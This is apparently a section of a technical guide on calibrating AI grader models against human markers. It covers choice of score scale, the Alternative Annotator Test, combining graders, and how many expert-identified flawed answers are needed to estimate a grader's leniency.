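| Scale | Agreement between students and models | Benchmarks on which it was the best scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 4 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 1 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 1 |

The evidence for the 0–5 scale is modest. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and the difference between 0.853 and 0.840 is small. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment didn't test whether fewer possible marks improve agreement. The models were fairly old and had their reasoning phases turned off.

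The choice of grader affected agreement more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596. The task mattered even more. Agreement ranged from 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to 0.517 for judging chatbot answers.

Li and colleagues also converted each model's scores on the three scales to a range of 0 to 1 and compared them. On average, a model's agreement with itself was 0.96 on moral choices but only 0.74 on chatbot answers. Converting a model's marks out of 10 to marks out of 5 therefore doesn't reliably produce the marks it would have given on the shorter scale. Developers should choose the scale before they calibrate a grader, and recalibrate if they change the scale.

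### Testing whether a model can replace a marker

A developer who would otherwise hire another marker needs to know whether a model would do the job about as well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test. It leaves out one human marker and checks, for each piece of work, whether the model's score or that person's is closer to the other people's scores. Let ρ_h be the share of work on which the human is at least as close as the model, and ρ_f the share on which the model is at least as close as the human. The model "wins" against that person if there is statistically significant evidence that

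ρ_h − ρ_f < ε

Because the model is cheaper than a person, the allowance ε lets it win even if it is slightly worse. The test repeats the comparison for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The winning rate, ω, is the share of people the model wins against, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Nagl and colleagues used an allowance of 0.15. For each of the five reviewers, the table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini's grade was at least as close as that reviewer's to the grades the others gave the same solution.

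| Reviewer | Human-written solutions | Model at least as close | Win | Model-written solutions | Model at least as close | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 57% | No | 7 | 29% | No |
| B | 19 | 68% | Yes | 11 | 9% | No |
| C | 15 | 73% | Yes | 9 | 67% | No |
| D | 21 | 62% | Yes | 9 | 56% | No |
| E | 21 | 48% | No | 9 | 44% | No |

GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, where it won against three of five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60. It failed on model-written solutions, where it won against none. The results were the same when Nagl and colleagues used the grade from the person who wrote each case as the reference. Of the other five graders, only Claude Opus 4.7 passed on human-written solutions, and none passed on model-written ones.

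The drop from 0.60 to 0.00 exaggerates the difference, because winning is harder with fewer solutions. Opus was at least as close as reviewer C on eight of nine model-written solutions, which counted as a win, but seven of nine against reviewer D was not enough. Its winning rate fell from 0.60 on human-written solutions to 0.20 on model-written ones, even though it was at least as close as the reviewers more often on the model-written ones (64% on average, compared with 54%).

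For GPT-5.4-mini, however, the average fell from 62% to 41%, and its correlation with the reviewers' average scores fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The pass is also uncertain, because with only five reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established.

Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.4-mini only on human-written solutions would have approved it for model-written ones without evidence that it could grade them. In high-school mathematics, by contrast, graders were more accurate on AI-written answers than on students' answers. Calibration therefore has to use the kind of work that the model will grade.

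The test is also easier to pass when the human markers disagree. If their marks were completely random, a model that gave random marks could pass. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' law exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

For this reason, *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends reporting human agreement alongside the result, and warns that the test can't detect errors that the model and the people share. The paper adapts the test for cases in which different people mark different items, as in exams. The adapted test compares agreement within a group that includes the model with agreement among people alone, and often needs only about 100 items.

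Models that fail the test individually may pass when their scores are combined. Fan and colleagues found that on the Swiss law exams, only leading commercial models and very large reasoning models passed on their own. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, passed together when the researchers took the lower of their two scores for each answer. For the benchmark itself, the researchers added GPT-4o and took the lowest of the three scores.

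Taking the lowest of several graders' scores counteracts leniency, but it makes the combined score too severe when the graders are already accurate. If three unbiased graders make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, their lowest score will be about 8.5 points too low on average. Developers therefore have to calibrate the combined score as well as each grader.

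### How much flawed work the test needs

Passing the replacement test doesn't tell a developer how many flawed answers a grader will accept. To estimate the true negative rate (q0), the developer needs flawed answers that experts have identified. With m independent flawed answers, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[q0(1 − q0)/m]

If q0 is 0.60, 30 flawed answers give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.24/30) = 0.175, or about 18 percentage points. The last column below shows how this margin affects a corrected score when the grader approves 65% of a model's answers and accepts exactly 90% of sound ones. The best estimate is then that half the answers are sound.

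| Flawed answers | Margin of error for q0 | Corrected share of sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 23%–63% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 38%–58% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 42%–56% |
| 370 | ±5 points | 44%–55% |

With 30 flawed answers, the developer can't tell whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. Two hundred narrow the range of plausible accuracy considerably, but experts have to find them. About a third of the proofs in QEDBench were flawed, so experts would have to grade about 620 such proofs to find 200, or about 2,700 pieces of work if only 7.5% were flawed. Planting errors in sound work is quicker, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

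The formula also assumes the answers are independent. If the 200 flawed answers consist of ten answers to each of 20 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 answers count as only about 105 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 9 points instead of 7. Using many questions with a few answers each is therefore better.

Developers can test a grader model more thoroughly than examination boards can test each marker. A board has to monitor tens of thousands of markers, and a marker who marks 1,000 answers sees only about 50 seeds. A developer who uses one grader model can test it on all the seeds. But a blind spot in that model affects everything it grades, whereas a pupil whose papers go to several markers may get some lenient markers and some strict ones.

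### When the model changes

Calibration applies to a particular model with particular instructions. DeShong and colleagues argue that researchers should develop a repeatable way of choosing graders, because any recommended model may be out of date within months. A company can also update a model without changing its name. Nagl and colleagues recorded the date of each run because the companies returned no version number for the graders.

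Using the same seeds before and after a change to the grader makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old grader accepts 80 of 200 flawed answers and the new one accepts 100, an increase of 10 percentage points. If each graded a different set of 200, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the increase could be due to chance. If both graded the same answers, and 30 verdicts changed from "reject" to "accept" while 10 changed the other way, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the new grader would almost certainly be more lenient.

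If the change is large enough to matter, the developer can't compare new scores with old ones. Nagl and colleagues regraded every solution when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as their main grader. The models' broad ranking stayed the same, but their scores changed.
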